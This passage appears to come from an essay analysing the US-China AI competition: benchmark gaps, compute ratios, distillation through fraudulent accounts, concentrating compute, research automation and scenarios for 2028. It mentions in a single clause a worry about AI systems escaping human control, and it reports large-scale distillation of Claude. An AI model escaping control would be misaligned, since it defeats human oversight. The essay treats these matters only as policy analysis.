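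Other tests still showed a gap. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire cites a joint American and British government assessment that put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, reports that K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5 scored 163. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a five-point gap equals about four months of progress. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency in November that American laboratories led by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

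Analysts disagree partly because they convert scores into months differently. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can compare it with the next American model above, the next one below, or a trend line fitted through all of them. Epoch AI found in May that the best openly released models were four months behind closed ones, with an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, that gap would be seven months.

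CAISI's trend also covers only publicly released models. It leaves out any that American companies keep to themselves or release only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

At a nine-month doubling time, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 1.7-fold compute advantage. The actual advantage is about tenfold, so Chinese developers are making up a factor of nearly six in some other way.

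**Shared methods.** AI improves through better methods as well as more compute. If a share m of progress comes from methods, and Chinese developers learn each method d months late, the lag becomes

lag = (1 − m) × T × log₂(R) + m × d

Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to methods. With m at one half and no delay, a tenfold compute gap at T = 9 gives a lead of 15 months instead of 30, and a six-month delay would add three months. Both results are consistent with Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years.

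The leading laboratories' compute also grows faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, which means it doubled every six months. With T set to six months, the formula gives ten months, close to the test results. Nobody knows m or d well, so this fit shows only that shared methods could explain most of the difference.

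Methods spread as researchers read one another's papers, study the documents that companies publish with their models, and change employers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *Why America Wins* that this is why all the big developers in the United States and China are within about a year of each other.

A developer can also send a competitor's model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models, but American developers' terms of service forbid competitors from distilling theirs. SCSP reports that Anthropic accused four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. The counts cover different periods.

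| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

Anthropic attributed almost 200 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to DeepSeek, but CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro the best Chinese model it had tested by April. That is some evidence against distillation being the main reason Chinese laboratories come so close with far less compute, though some of DeepSeek's copying may have gone undetected or used other companies' models. Just Security cites Brookings's view that distillation may be part of the reason. McGuire says distillation replaces only part of the training process. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says benchmarks can't separate them from copying. Distillation requires a model to copy, so it is more useful for staying close to the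 leader than for overtaking it.

The 8.1-to-1 ratio includes rented chips, but Chinese companies seem to save their best foreign chips for their most important models. According to McGuire, the White House said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asia.

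**Efficient engineering.** CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. But a low price for users doesn't prove that training was efficient. The AI Futures Project notes that early reports put DeepSeek's training budget at $6 million, while a later analysis put the company's costs closer to $1.6 billion. Astral Codex Ten finds no sign that Chinese models need less compute than American ones of the same quality.

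American AI compute is spread across many companies and uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together probably had less than half. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Chinese compute is also spread out, and on these estimates American compute is, if anything, slightly more concentrated, because the American advantage is 10 to 1 among the top five developers and 8.1 to 1 among all users. This spread can therefore explain the close race only if Chinese developers use a larger share of their chips for training and a smaller share for serving users, which is plausible because the American companies have more customers.

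### What if China gave its chips to one project?

The AI Futures Project made the best-known argument that China could offset its shortage by concentrating its compute. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and expected those shares to last through 2027. Google had about 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent.

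In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Beijing starts pooling chips in 2026 and soon puts 10 of China's 15 percentage points of world AI compute into one national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, or 1.5 to 2 times as much as that project, even though the United States as a whole has five times as much compute as China. If compute doubles every nine months, the company's advantage is equivalent to a lead of five to nine months, or about half that if methods are shared. The AI Futures Project forecast that China would lag by three to six months through 2028.

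Recent figures suggest that concentrating compute could have at least as large an effect. Pilz and Khan's estimates for December 2026 imply that Chinese companies can use about 5 million H100e in total, while the five largest American developers average 3.4 million each. A Chinese developer with two-thirds of the Chinese total would have 3.3 million, about the same as the American average and ten times what the largest Chinese developers have now.

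In practice the pool would be smaller, because a third of the Chinese total is in other countries, where Beijing can't easily reassign it and American rules may soon cut it off. Two-thirds of what is left would be 2.2 million H100e, and the average large American developer would have about 1.5 times as much. The Chinese chips are also a mixture of Ascends, H20s and better Nvidia chips at many separate sites, so engineers would struggle to use them for one training run but could more easily spread experiments across them.

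A national project with 3.3 million H100e would leave other Chinese users with much less compute. It would need all of the roughly 1.6 million H100e held by the five largest developers and half of what everyone else has, including cloud customers, hospitals, universities and the armed forces. Beijing could reduce the harm by leaving the H20s to companies with users to serve, but it would still have to cut the revenue of companies such as Alibaba and rely on a single team. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan each produced a large model using its own approach, and a national project would end much of that competition.

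American compute is becoming concentrated in fewer companies without a government order. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

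### Experiments and users

Lennart Heim argues that export controls do much less to stop a single training run than to limit other uses of compute. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products, try out new ones or supply a large market.

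Suppose an average top-five developer in each country trains a model on 100,000 H100e for three months. The Chinese developer would use nearly a third of its roughly 325,000 H100e, while the American developer would use 3 percent of its total. Their models might be equally good. But during those months, the American developer would have 3.3 million H100e left for experiments and customers, about 15 times the Chinese developer's 225,000, although its total compute is about ten times as large.

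Heim thinks the number of users matters more than who has the best model. If AI systems can do the work of office staff, a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many, in fields from drug discovery to AI research. American capacity for this kind of work is growing especially fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, and most new chips go to American companies.

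Heim also predicted in spring 2025 that China would probably match American models that year. It did not, by CAISI's and Epoch AI's measures, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have since come close enough to support the broader argument. Heim added that the controls might affect single training runs more as clusters grow. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, about a third of all that Huawei had sold by March 2026.

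A compute advantage could turn into a longer lead in models by letting researchers run more experiments. Researchers find better methods by testing many ideas, and most of those tests need chips. Anthropic argues that compute therefore compounds into better algorithms. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI systems expand the research workforce 1,000 times, with every added researcher as good as the best humans. Progress in the model sped up only 25 times, because the researchers had to wait for compute. On that evidence, China's large supply of engineers can't make up for its shortage of chips.

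The recent record weakens the argument that extra compute widens a lead by allowing more experiments. American companies have had a large compute advantage for years, but Epoch AI's data show no steady growth in China's lag since 2023. Either the extra experiments produce little, or their results spread too quickly to help the company that paid for them.

### When AI research is automated

A lead in chips has to be renewed every year. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the chips installed by the end of 2026 will provide 40 percent of the total a year later and 6 percent after three years. The lead in 2027 therefore depends heavily on the existing stock, and later leads depend mostly on orders and factory space. Most of the factories that will make new chips through about 2028 are open or under construction, and American companies have bought much of their output.

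If AI systems take over most AI research in that period, China will have little time to respond. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial years to be 2027 and 2028, too early for Chinese factories or power stations to make much difference. Each month of lag would also matter more. If automated research were five times as fast as today's, a seven-month lag would equal almost three years of progress at the present pace, at least until Chinese laboratories automated their own research.

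Industrial capacity matters more if automation comes later. The AI Futures Project says China will be in a strong position if automation doesn't happen until the 2030s. It expects significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. Earlier calculations of when Huawei might match Nvidia's output gave dates between 2033 and 2037. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, but now expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to approach the leading American ones.

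Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep quadrupling their compute once they use most of the world's supply, unless annual investment of around $1 trillion more than doubles each year. If American compute doubled only every two years, a tenfold gap would amount to a lead of 80 months instead of 30. But slower American growth would also make it much easier for China to narrow the gap.

China may not need the best model if AI spreads through the economy over many years. Astral Codex Ten describes a "fast follow" strategy in which Beijing accepts being one or two years behind for a decade while it builds a chip industry and puts AI into factories, robots and weapons. This strategy would fail if a one-year lead were enough for American systems to become far more capable than any human.

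### Scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper from May 2026 describes two possible futures. The company is an interested party because it competes with Chinese developers, accuses them of copying its models, and would benefit from policies that restrict them.

| | AI Futures Project | Anthropic, with tighter policy | Anthropic, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American compute advantage | about 5 times | about 11 times | not given |
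| Lead in models | 3 to 6 months | 12 to 24 months and growing | a few months |
| Smuggling and rented chips | continue | much reduced | continue |
| Spread of American methods | secrets and finished models stolen | distillation disrupted | distillation continues |

Anthropic took the 11-fold figure from an outside estimate of what stronger controls would achieve. If T is nine months and half of progress comes from methods, an 11-fold advantage gives a lead of about 16 months, even if Chinese developers learn those methods immediately. To extend the lead to 24 months, American developers would have to keep their methods secret for almost a year and a half. The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can do this, because very strict security would slow research and drive researchers away.

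Tighter chip controls would probably not be enough on their own. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, the American compute advantage would rise from about 8 times to 12 times. By the formula, that increase is worth five months, or two and a half if methods are shared. Added to today's six to nine months, that would give a lead of about a year at best. The rest of Anthropic's range depends on stopping distillation, or on compute compounding in a way not yet seen in the data.

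The two organisations agree that enforcing export controls is very important. The AI Futures Project thinks enforcement could determine whether the American lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or lasts beyond 2035. However, it would prefer an international agreement to a race, and it worries more about AI systems escaping human control than about China winning. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go better if the United States is far ahead.

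### How the lead could end while the compute gap remains

A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would immediately have the finished model without needing the compute to train it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals weights but never fully catches up, because the American companies soon train a better model. China could also run only about a tenth as many copies as they could. Theft would do the most damage if it happened just as models became able to do AI research, because the stolen model could then help China build its successor.

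The United States could shrink its lead by allowing chip sales to China. The B30A sales it considered in 2025 would have cut its advantage in new compute from 31 times to 4 times or less. By the basic formula, that would have shortened its lead from 45 months to 18 or less.

The United States could also slow down deliberately. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. How much of its lead the country would lose depends on the form the slowdown takes. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety laws under discussion when the post was written would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. That reduction would shorten the lead by roughly eight days.

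A six-month halt to training would reduce the American lead in models much more. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, they would close most or all of today's gap, although they would progress more slowly without new American models to learn from. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argues that Washington therefore needs to make sure China shows the same restraint. American companies could keep installing chips during a halt, so they would resume training with their compute advantage intact.
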